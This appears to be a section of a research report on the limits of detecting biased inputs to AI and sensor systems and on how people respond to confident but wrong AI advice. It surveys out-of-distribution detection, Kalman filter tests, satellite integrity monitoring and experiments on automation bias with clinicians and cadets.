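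Kahn and colleagues expect trained people to notice when a confident system is wrong. Training is a sufficient safeguard only if people still notice these errors under pressure and after months of using software that is nearly always right. Zerilli and colleagues expect attention to fade as the software improves. Studies of how people respond to wrong advice can test both predictions, as long as the participants are experienced users working at a realistic pace.

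Critics also believe that reviewers rarely have independent information or the time to use it. If they are right, better training would do little about errors in shared data. But a human decision is a much stronger safeguard than it appears in the Airwars story if reviewers routinely check other sources. Military and medical records could show which is more common, how often reviewers reject correct advice, and what the consequences are.

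Reviewers would have less work if software could warn them that its inputs were biased, because they could concentrate on the cases it flagged.

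## Whether a system can tell from its inputs alone that they are biased

Software can flag a biased input only if it differs from an accurate one in a way the software can measure. Many biased inputs do. For example, a cracked lens produces odd images, and a sudden 30-metre jump in a sensor's readings is inconsistent with its earlier ones. But some biased inputs are exactly what an accurate source would have produced in a different situation, and no program can give a useful warning about those from the inputs alone.

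### The impossibility argument

The sensor with 10 metres of noise and a 30-metre offset gives the simplest case:

1. Suppose an object is 130 metres away and the sensor has no offset. The readings scatter around 130 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres.
2. Suppose instead that the object is 100 metres away and the offset adds 30 metres. The readings again scatter around 130 metres with a standard deviation of 10 metres.
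3. Any particular sequence of readings is therefore equally probable in both situations.
4. A program that receives only the readings calculates its output from them, so every possible output, including a warning, is also equally probable in both.
5. If the program gives a false warning 5% of the time when the sensor is accurate, it will warn only 5% of the time when the sensor is 30 metres out.

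This holds for any program, however large or well trained. More readings do not help, because step 3 applies to sequences of any length.

The argument assumes that the program has no other information and that both situations are possible. If an engineer knows that the object is on a road between 95 and 105 metres away, readings around 130 metres reveal the fault. Without such a limit, the engineer could still tell the program that one sensor in ten has an offset. The program could then report a 10% chance of a fault, but it would report the same chance for the accurate sensor.

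Records work in the same way. A register may list two buildings as barracks, though one became a clinic last year. If the program's other inputs about the two buildings are also identical, it has to treat them alike. In practice, a recent satellite image might show ambulances outside the clinic. Each additional input is another chance for the two cases to differ, so what matters is how often real biases produce some difference in the inputs.

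### Estimating accuracy without labels

Even by studying many cases at once, a developer cannot work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without making assumptions about how the data have shifted. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for a developer who knows everything about the old inputs and their correct answers, and everything about the new inputs except their correct answers. The assumptions must determine how probable each answer is for each new input.

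In one of their examples, two kinds of shift produce the same inputs. This version uses simpler numbers. A classifier calls every long vehicle a launcher and every short one a truck. In the old data, half the vehicles were launchers, 90% of launchers were long and 30% of trucks were long, so the classifier was right 80% of the time. In the new data, 84% of vehicles are long.

| Explanation for the new data | Overall accuracy | Share of "launcher" answers that are right |
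|---|---|---|
| Launchers now make up 90% of vehicles | 88% | 96% |
| Long vehicles are more common, but 75% of them are launchers, as before | 77% | 75% |

Both explanations fit the new images perfectly, so the images cannot show whether the classifier has improved or got worse. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

Their own method finds the confidence threshold at which the share of old cases above the threshold equals the accuracy on those cases. It then estimates accuracy on new cases as the share of them above the same threshold. This assumes that the share and the accuracy also match on the new cases, which is often true. On most of their image and text collections, the estimates were off by 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on average. When the new images showed unfamiliar types within familiar categories, the best version was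 off by 7 to 18 points. Using the classifier's average confidence as the estimate was worse, with errors of 22 to 30 points on those images even after temperature scaling.

The method would not notice an outdated register, because neither the entries nor the confidence scores would change.

### Learning to detect unfamiliar data

Theorists have also asked whether a program trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied data from categories that were absent from training. They call detection learnable if a single training method approaches the best available detector as familiar data accumulate, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration.

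They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, this is impossible when the familiar and unfamiliar data overlap, meaning that the same input could come from either. It can be impossible even without overlap, because the training data don't show where the unfamiliar data will lie. But detection is learnable in some practical settings, such as when the unfamiliar images differ clearly in both content and style. A longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), extends the impossibility results to the ranking measure, which does not depend on a threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not remove the limit.

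Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and prove that detection is learnable if the unfamiliar data always lie at least some minimum distance from the familiar data, though the amount of training data needed may have no fixed limit. They also prove that having no overlap between the two kinds of data does not by itself guarantee learnability.

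The proofs don't depend on categories and apply to any two sources of data, so they cover a thermometer's readings before and after they shift by half a degree. But the biased readings don't meet the distance condition, because they are still ordinary temperatures.

### Testing a filter's prediction errors

Tracking software can look for faults by comparing a Kalman filter's prediction errors with their expected size. Engineers call the difference between a reading and its prediction the innovation. For a position along a line, the normalised innovation squared (NIS) is

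NIS = (reading − prediction)² / (P + R)

where P and R are again the variances of the prediction and the sensor's noise. As Barak Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, explains, the NIS follows a known distribution if the filter's assumptions are correct. For a single measured quantity, it averages 1 and exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. A much higher average suggests that the filter is understating its uncertainty.

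The test works well for a sudden fault. For a fixed object and a sensor with 10 metres of noise:

| Situation | Average NIS |
|---|---|
| No offset | 1.0 |
| 30-metre offset appears after 100 accurate readings | 9.9 at the next reading, 3.2 after another 100 |
| 30-metre offset from the start, no other information about position | 1.0 throughout |
| 30-metre offset from the start, and an independent starting position accurate to 5 metres | 8.2 at the first reading, 1.7 after 10, 1.01 after 100 |

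When the offset appears suddenly, a single reading exceeds the 3.84 threshold about 85% of the time. An offset present from the start cancels out of the innovation, which is the difference between a reading and its predicted value. An independent starting position helps only briefly, because the first readings conflict with it but also pull the estimate towards the biased position until the conflict disappears, so an engineer who started testing after 100 readings would find nothing wrong.

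A slow drift can also pass, especially if the filter allows for movement, because it then treats the drift as the object's own motion.

Many trackers discard readings with a high NIS before using the rest. This makes the remaining readings look better than they should, as Or shows. With a cut-off of 3.84, their average NIS is about 0.76 even when the filter is working perfectly. Software that adjusts the assumed noise to bring this average back to 1 will set the noise too low, which makes the filter overconfident and more likely to reject good readings.

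*Monitoring of sensor covariance consistency* (Krigman, Smith and Tipton, 2007) uses simulated sensors to show the problems that bias causes for innovation tests. It recommends testing the position estimates for bias instead. Outside a simulation, that requires another estimate of the position to compare them with.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

For images and text, developers use detectors that score how unfamiliar each input is. **Score-based** detectors use the classifier's own output, for instance by flagging inputs with low softmax confidence. **Distance-based** detectors flag inputs whose internal values in the network are far from those of the training data. **Disagreement-based** detectors run several networks and flag inputs on which the networks disagree.

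In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that score-based and distance-based detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. A low score mainly reflects ambiguity between the classes the classifier was trained on. A large distance means that the network's internal values are unusual, but a network learns only the features needed for its task. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so its internal values for the two overlapped. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

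Some of this error is due to the detector and some to the network. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the network's internal values, using labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, and it still couldn't fully separate the two in harder cases. Keeping only the most useful values improved one distance-based detector by more than 10 points on average. But the values that worked best for one unfamiliar collection made detection worse on others, and a developer does not know in advance which collection the system will encounter. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on stand-ins for unfamiliar data do not solve the basic problem.

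Disagreement between networks has a similar weakness, since those that learned the same shortcut will agree. Garg and colleagues estimated accuracy from the disagreement between two networks, and the estimates were off by about 6 points on shifted versions of ImageNet and by 21 to 30 points on unfamiliar types within familiar categories.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines the two numbers that researchers usually report for a detector. AUROC measures how well the detector's ranking separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The other is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

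*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 detectors that had never seen shifted images. All the images showed familiar categories. The table gives the best result any of the 14 achieved on each measure, next to the results of a detector trained on labelled examples of shifted images.

| Shifted images | Best AUROC without shifted examples | Lowest share missed | AUROC with shifted examples | Share missed |
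|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly gathered photographs | 59 | 92% | 91 | 47% |
| AI-generated images | 61 | 91% | 93 | 33% |
| Corrupted photographs | 80 | 66% | 78 | 46% |
| Drawings and other artistic versions | 87 | 57% | 72 | 88% |

The 14 detectors did best on drawings, which differ obviously from photographs, and barely beat guessing on newly gathered photographs. Labelled examples helped greatly with the subtle shifts, but the detector trained on them did worse on the drawings than the best of the others. Gabetni and colleagues' own method needs no labels for the shifted images. It starts from images known to be familiar and searches a mixed, unlabelled pool for groups that differ from them. With one common network, it reached an AUROC of 85 on the newly gathered photographs but missed 64% of them.

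Other recent tests found the same pattern. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 models and found that they generally performed worst on the unfamiliar images most similar to the training data. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), six standard detectors had average AUROCs of 63–72 under severe image corruption and missed 77–85% of unfamiliar images.

A detector that misses 92% of images from a subtly different source is almost useless for deciding which individual cases a person should review. If 100 of 10,000 images come from such a source, the detector flags 8 of them, along with 495 of the other 9,900. A reviewer would have to check about 60 flagged images to find one from the new source.

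The same weak detector can be useful for a whole batch. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 58 means that the average score of 500 shifted images will be about six standard errors from the average for normal images. An operator could then be almost certain that something had changed, but would find it harder to establish what. If a ward's average temperature rises by half a degree, the thermometer may have started to read high or the ward may have admitted sicker patients.

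### What independent redundancy adds

A second source can give the system something to compare a single sensor against. Suppose two trackers each report a standard deviation of 1 metre, but their estimates differ by 30 metres. If their errors are independent, the difference should have a standard deviation of about 1.4 metres. A 30-metre gap is therefore practically impossible unless something is wrong, though it does not show which tracker is at fault.

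In this example, the true position is 100 metres. With a third tracker, the software can identify which tracker is wrong, provided only one is. It leaves out each tracker in turn and checks whether the other two agree.

| Tracker left out | Gap between the others if A, B and C report 130, 100 and 101 m | Gap between the others if A, B and C report 130, 131 and 100 m |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 m | 31 m |
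| B | 29 m | 30 m |
| C | 30 m | 1 m |

When only tracker A is wrong, the software correctly excludes it. When A and B share an offset, the software excludes C, the only accurate tracker, and reports a position about 30 metres off. If all three shared the offset, their readings would match and the software would raise no alarm.

Satellite navigation has the most developed version of this method, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). Aircraft have used it with GPS since the mid-1990s. A receiver measures its distance from each satellite to calculate its three coordinates and the error of its clock. Four measurements can always be made to fit these four unknowns exactly, so they don't contradict each other even if a satellite is faulty. With a fifth satellite in view, the receiver may be able to detect a large error but not trace it to a satellite, as the National Academies'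 *The Global Positioning System* (1995) explains. With six or more, it may be able to identify the faulty one.

Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, describe the procedure:

1. The receiver checks whether all the measurements are consistent. One common test compares the position from all the satellites with the positions it gets by leaving some out. Another adds up the squared mismatches between the measurements and the best-fitting position.
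2. If the result exceeds a threshold, the receiver looks for a satellite, or group of satellites, whose removal makes the rest consistent.
3. If it finds one, it continues without those satellites. Otherwise it stops providing a position for the operation, and a pilot might have to abandon the approach.

Designers have to limit both missed faults and unnecessary interruptions. Removing a satellite reduces interruptions but adds the risk of removing the wrong one. Joerger and Pervan calculate the danger for the worst possible fault of each type, so they don't have to guess how large faults usually are. They still need an estimate of how often satellites fail and a correct description of the normal errors.

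More satellites help a receiver detect faults, but they also raise the chance that at least one satellite is faulty. One navigation system gives a receiver in Chicago about five to ten measurements at a time, while four systems together give 25 to 35. The European Space Agency (ESA) cautions that with many satellites in view, it may no longer be safe to ignore the possibility of several faults at once. *Implementation of the Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm* (2023) describes a proposed successor to RAIM that uses several navigation systems and two radio frequencies.

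Joerger and Pervan's mathematics also shows that these tests cannot detect a set of errors that looks exactly like a change of position. The tests use combinations of measurements in which the true position cancels out, so such errors cancel too. An attacker who transmitted consistent false signals for another location would therefore leave no contradiction for the receiver to find.

Sources that copy the same record can agree on a wrong answer even without an attacker. Suppose two programs each misclassify 10% of buildings. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same building 1% of the time. If both take their answers from one register, they will be wrong together 10% of the time, and the second program's answer adds no evidence. Treating them as two sources counts the same evidence twice, an error that also occurs in sensor networks. Analysts should count separate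 observations of the building rather than the databases that repeat them.

Schaub (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Information Source Performance*, extends consistency checks to many kinds of source. His method uses trusted sources to predict what the others should report, then measures how far their reports differ from the prediction. When nobody knows which sources to trust, it leaves out one source at a time, as RAIM does. He assumes a complete description of how the sources depend on one another, an assumption that would fail if, for example, two agencies had bought the same commercial database without disclosing it.

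### Evidence from outside the inputs

A known landmark can reveal a sensor's offset directly. If a surveyor has established that a tower is 500 metres away and 100 readings average 530 metres, the offset is about 30 metres, give or take 2. An engineer can subtract it from later readings if it is the same for the tower and the target. Measuring an offset that grows with distance would require landmarks at several distances.

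Physical limits expose some errors. If a tracker places a ship 25 metres inland, its estimate is off by at least 25 metres. But in open water the tracker could be off by 30 metres without placing the ship anywhere impossible, so passing this check is weak evidence against small errors.

**Dates and provenance** help with records. Provenance is the history of an item of data, including who first observed it, when, and what happened to it afterwards. It can show that three reports came from one informant, or that nobody has inspected a building for six years. Software can then merge the reports or lower its confidence in the building's entry, but it still can't tell whether the building has changed use.

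**Random audits** measure how often the data are wrong. If 10% of a register's entries are wrong, visits to 29 randomly chosen sites have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the same chance requires about 300 visits. Audits supply the labels that were missing in Garg and colleagues' impossibility result. However, audits do not show which of the unvisited entries are wrong, and they can miss a problem concentrated in places that inspectors cannot reach. Schaub accepts that comparison with ground truth gives high confidence, but says it is often too expensive or otherwise infeasible, particularly in operations centres with many distant sources.

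An AI agent could collect some of this evidence itself, for instance by looking up an inspection date or requesting a new image, but it would then be relying on more than its original inputs. The value of the check would depend on the source of the new information. A search that returned another copy of the old register would make the agent more confident but no more accurate.

### An experiment on plausible biases

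The detector tests above used photographs, drawings and corrupted or generated images. They do not show how well detectors would do on outdated records, small offsets or copied reports. An experiment on a program that classifies buildings from satellite images, written reports and a register could measure this:

1. Inspectors visit a random sample of buildings and record their current use without seeing the program's answers.
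2. The researchers introduce realistic biases into randomly chosen cases. They take outdated entries from an old copy of the register, shift some map positions by an amount within the normal scatter, and add reports copied from a single mistaken source. They leave the other cases unchanged.
3. A separate team, which doesn't know which biases to expect, builds several warning systems. One uses only the program's normal inputs. Others also receive a second source based on the same register, an independent source, or inspection dates and provenance.
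4. The team sets each system to give false warnings in 5% of unbiased cases. The researchers then measure how many biased cases each one flags, and how many of the program's confident mistakes.

With about 140 biased and 140 unbiased cases for each type of bias, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting that a system flags biased cases more often than unbiased ones, if the true rates are 15% and 5%. They should also include pairs of buildings with identical inputs but different uses. A system limited to those inputs must give both buildings in a pair the same chance of a warning. If it tells them apart better than chance, information about the answer has leaked into the data.

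The inputs-only system's result on the remaining cases would show how often plausible biases leave usable evidence in the inputs. If the system flagged 60% of the program's confident mistakes, it could save reviewers a lot of work. If it flagged 6%, an organisation would do better to spend the money on independent sources and inspections.

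## Whether people discount a confident system that is wrong

When software gives no warning about a biased input, only the person reading its answer can stop the mistake. That person may follow wrong advice, which is called automation bias, or reject right advice, which is called algorithm aversion. Experimenters usually measure both by asking people for their own answer, showing them the machine's answer and recording who switches.

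In most of these experiments, people followed confident wrong advice often enough to become less accurate, and few noticed without help that a confidence score was too high. Experience and quick feedback helped. However, the experiments were short, and nearly all gave people some evidence of their own to compare with the machine's answer.

### How much weight people give the score

In the 2026 conference paper *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 adults 20 hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw an AI system's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the advice to be right for ten of the puzzles, which made it more accurate than people in a pilot study, who had solved only about 26% alone.

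Confidence matched the outcome for eight puzzles, meaning it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one. It did not match for seven, and it was medium for the other five.

| Result | Confidence matched the outcome | Confidence was the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Share of responses that used the advice appropriately | 47% | 25% |
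| Odds ratio for giving up a right answer after wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Odds ratio for keeping a wrong answer after right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

An odds ratio above 1 means that people made the error more often than they gave the better response. Participants who had solved a puzzle themselves therefore kept their answer more often than not, even when wrong advice came with high confidence, but that confidence made them considerably more likely to give it up. The largest effect came from low confidence, which led many people to ignore advice that would have corrected them.

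Fregosi and colleagues call a single answer "calibrated" if its confidence matched the outcome, but calibration usually describes many answers taken together. Even a perfectly calibrated system gives some wrong answers with high confidence, and their labels would count those as miscalibrated. Their experiment therefore tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice would do well on the puzzles labelled calibrated and badly on the others, which is roughly what happened. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

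Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied calibration in the usual sense. They asked 126 people whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for the second and 80% for the third.

After ten practice photographs without feedback, only 26% of the group with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three descriptions offered. Most thought its confidence was about right. On 30 more photographs, this group's rate of accepting bad advice was 41%, compared with 28% in the group with the well-calibrated AI. The advice raised this group's accuracy by 7 points, compared with 12 in the well-calibrated group.

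In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, an experiment in which people and AI systems answered questions together, stated confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues came closest to testing systematic bias, in an experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part online. Each read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease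 were present.

Clinicians judged the first two patients without help, the next six with an AI model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some predictions came from a standard model and some from models the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap marking the parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which have no bearing on pneumonia.

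Clinicians working alone were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the models changed that figure.

| Model | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased models lowered diagnostic accuracy by two to four times as much as the standard model raised it. Without heatmaps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them, but the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost without them.

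The bias was in the model and not in the symptoms, laboratory results or X-ray, so these clinicians had plenty of evidence against a wrong prediction. They would have had less if the laboratory results had been wrong too. But each clinician saw only six patients with a model's predictions, which gave them little chance to learn how the model behaved. The participants were also younger than average, and a web survey leaves out the colleagues, further tests and chances to re-examine a patient that a hospital provides.

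### Whether expertise protects

Very experienced specialists resist wrong advice better than beginners, but two experiments gave different results on how well they resist it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In the other experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which were false alarms.

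| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | With a false alarm from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The most experienced readers of brain scans were not swayed by false alarms, but wrong suggestions about mammograms nearly halved the accuracy of even the most experienced radiologists. Checking a marked spot on a brain scan may be easier than reconsidering the rating of a whole mammogram. The brain-scan percentages come from only 30 readings in each group. The drop in mammogram accuracy overstates the harm, because it compares readings made with wrong suggestions to readings made with right ones, not to unaided readings.

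A low confidence score could in principle make people more cautious about an AI's answer. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, showed eight French pathologists 115 slides of throat biopsies, with and without AI. With AI, the screen showed the model's diagnosis and its confidence, both as a percentage and as a label of "high" or "low". The AI helped overall, raising the share of invasive cancers that the pathologists recognised from 83% to 89%.

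In the 312 assisted readings of slides with cancer, the pathologists missed the cancer 35 times. In 19 of those readings, which involved six slides, the AI had also missed it, each time with low confidence. Some pathologists had correctly diagnosed cancer on four of these slides when working alone. The less experienced pathologists accepted badly wrong predictions despite the AI's low confidence, while two specialists chose a more serious diagnosis that was closer to the truth.

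The pathologists did not always defer to high scores either. The model mistook a less serious lesion for cancer on three slides, twice with high confidence, and the pathologists corrected all three errors. They also overruled some correct cancer diagnoses that the model had made with high confidence. They evidently relied heavily on their own reading of the slide, which is encouraging when the slide is sound.

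Two smaller studies also suggest caution about confidence displays. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells with an uncertainty score on the screen, and agreed with the AI in 12 of 30 responses where it was wrong. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of infected tissue on spinal scans. Those who saw uncertainty information rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took 39 seconds per case instead of 45, which is an improvement only if they still catch the AI's errors.

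Wrong advice can also change people's decisions without changing the judgments they report, so an experiment that records only those judgments can miss the effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of breast-cancer risk. They changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct diagnostic category.

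### Cadets and the public

The military evidence is thinner. The main experiment, which Kahn and colleagues use to argue for training, tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. The cadets used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each.

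After most answers, a supposed team member offered an identification, and the cadet could switch to it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether the advice was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

For comparison, Kahn and colleagues used an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They selected the 702 participants who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the full sample, people switched more readily when the adviser was supposedly well tested. Over-reliance followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

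| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of the rounds where that advice was wrong (adjusted for background) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to right advice, as a share of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

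The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they were also much better at the task. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI. However, the two surveys were three years apart, and AI tools became far more familiar in between.

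Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as algorithm aversion, and conclude that both groups rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The figure probably overstates aversion. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and an algorithm gave the advice in four of the nine conditions, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with algorithmic advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, which seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet whose first answer was right, and who kept it after receiving the same advice, would count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer.

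Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The overall switching rates are 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public in the paper's text, but 14% and 23% in its summary tables, with no explanation of the difference.) Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made little difference to either group.

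Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the way the system was described had no connection with whether its advice was right. A system that had passed thorough tests in the wrong conditions would presumably get the same extra trust. The paper calls these descriptions "high confidence" and "low confidence", but cadets never saw a confidence score for an individual answer, so the experiment does not show how they would react to a displayed score of 90%.

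Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% volunteered, and they received a small amount of course credit. They were students rather than serving officers, and the survey took a median of 12 minutes. The time limits created some pressure, but nobody was tired, in danger or facing a queue of other cases.

Cadets could also check the advice in the easier rounds by comparing the aircraft with a guide. The harder rounds hid some of the evidence, so they are more like a decision based on poor data. But Kahn and colleagues left them out of their analysis of accuracy because nobody could be sure of the answer.

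### Learning that a score is too high

People can learn to correct an inflated confidence score if they find out quickly whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and learned the outcome at once. There were equal numbers of dots of each colour, so the confidence scores were the only useful information. Each person did 50 trials with one of four kinds of score, and the AI was right half the time with every kind.

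| Kind of score | Right judgements in the first 10 trials | Right judgements in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when the AI was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that converts the AI's stated confidence, c, into the probability v that a person privately gives it of being right:

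log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in its confidence. After each outcome, both change in proportion to the person's error. When the AI states 50% confidence, the second term is zero and only b matters. Among people with the overconfident AI, b fell on average from 0.62 to −1.9, so a typical participant took a stated 50% to mean about 65% at the start and about 13% by the end.

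This is much like recalibration, except that the user does it instead of a developer. It worked because the overconfident AI still gave its right answers higher scores than its wrong ones. A user who accepted answers scored above 75% and rejected the rest could have judged 97% of the answers correctly. If a bias raises the scores of wrong answers to match those of right ones, users can learn to trust the system less in general but not which answers to reject. Reversed scores were also hard to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them never learned to do it reliably.

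Warnings and a little feedback may not make people more accurate when they use an overconfident AI. In a second experiment with city photographs, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether their AI was overconfident and gave them feedback on the ten practice photographs. The share who recognised overconfidence rose from 26% to 74%. Participants accepted bad advice less often (32%, down from 41%) but rejected good advice more often (80%, up from 73%). The AI improved their accuracy by 8 points, which is not significantly different from the 7 points without any warning.

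Participants who learned that the score was inflated also lost trust in the AI's answers, although 70% of the answers were right in every group. The warning didn't specify how inflated the scores were, so participants had to work that out themselves. Stating the AI's real accuracy at each level of confidence might have helped more.

An inflated confidence score can also make people surer of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence and could stay there after the AI was no longer involved. Feedback on whether each decision was right weakened the effect. A reviewer who has used an overconfident system for months may therefore check its output less independently than she did on the first day.

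Marusich, Files and colleagues at the US Army's research laboratory point out in *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts* that most experiments of this kind use a system whose reliability never changes. They review evidence that trust often lags well behind changes in a system's reliability. People also adjust their trust less and less as they gain experience with a stable system. An analyst who has seen hundreds of right answers will probably keep trusting the system for some time after a sensor slips or a register goes out of date.

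### When the user sees the same biased inputs

Following a confident machine is often reasonable. Suppose an analyst is 70% sure that a building is a clinic, and the system reports 90% confidence that it is a barracks. If the building must be one or the other, both were equally likely beforehand, and the two judgements are independent and calibrated, then

odds of a barracks = (0.9/0.1) × (0.3/0.7) = 3.9

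That is a probability of 79%, so the analyst should switch. She should keep her own answer only if she has reason to think the system is right less than 70% of the time in cases like this one. The reason could be evidence the system did not use, or a record of its past mistakes.

An analyst who works from the same data as the system can't use those data to detect the errors they share. Suppose an old register lists 1,000 sites as military and 600 of them still are. If the system and the analyst both rely on the register, she will agree with the system about all 1,000, including the 400 that are no longer military. Training her to be sceptical would not help her find the 400, because they look the same to her as the other 600, so she could only reject more sites of both kinds.

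Now suppose she has a recent photograph of each site, from which she can tell military from civilian use 85% of the time. She will object to 340 of the 400 sites the system got wrong and 90 of the 600 it got right. When she objects, the system is wrong 79% of the time, so her doubts are worth acting on.

Feedback based on the old register would not help either, because the learning that Li and Steyvers observed would increase her trust in a system that is wrong 40% of the time.

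The experiments on photographs, puzzles and patients mostly let participants look at the problem for themselves, and nobody had tampered with what they saw. The results therefore probably overstate how well people do when bias affects their own evidence as well as the machine's. None of the experiments tested an experienced analyst who had only an outdated record to look at.

### A field trial

Experiments lasting minutes also cannot test Zerilli and colleagues' prediction that attention fades as software becomes more reliable. The scripted systems were wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, whereas a system in service might be wrong in 5%. A longer trial with experienced users could settle both matters:

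1. Radiologists or image analysts work with the system for several months, on normal shifts and at their normal pace. The researchers mix past cases into the daily work, so that no patient or building depends on the answers to them.
2. Partway through, the researchers add plausible biases to some of these cases, such as outdated records or small sensor offsets, and leave the system's confidence as it is.
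3. They assign users at random to see no score, the original score, or the score with a note of the conditions in which testers checked it. Half of each group can also consult an independent source, and half receive the true answer within a day.
4. In a random half of the cases, users record their own answer before they see the system's. Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that deciding first reduces over-reliance, so the researchers should measure its effect separately.
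5. The researchers count wrong advice followed, right advice rejected, final accuracy, time taken and the action chosen.

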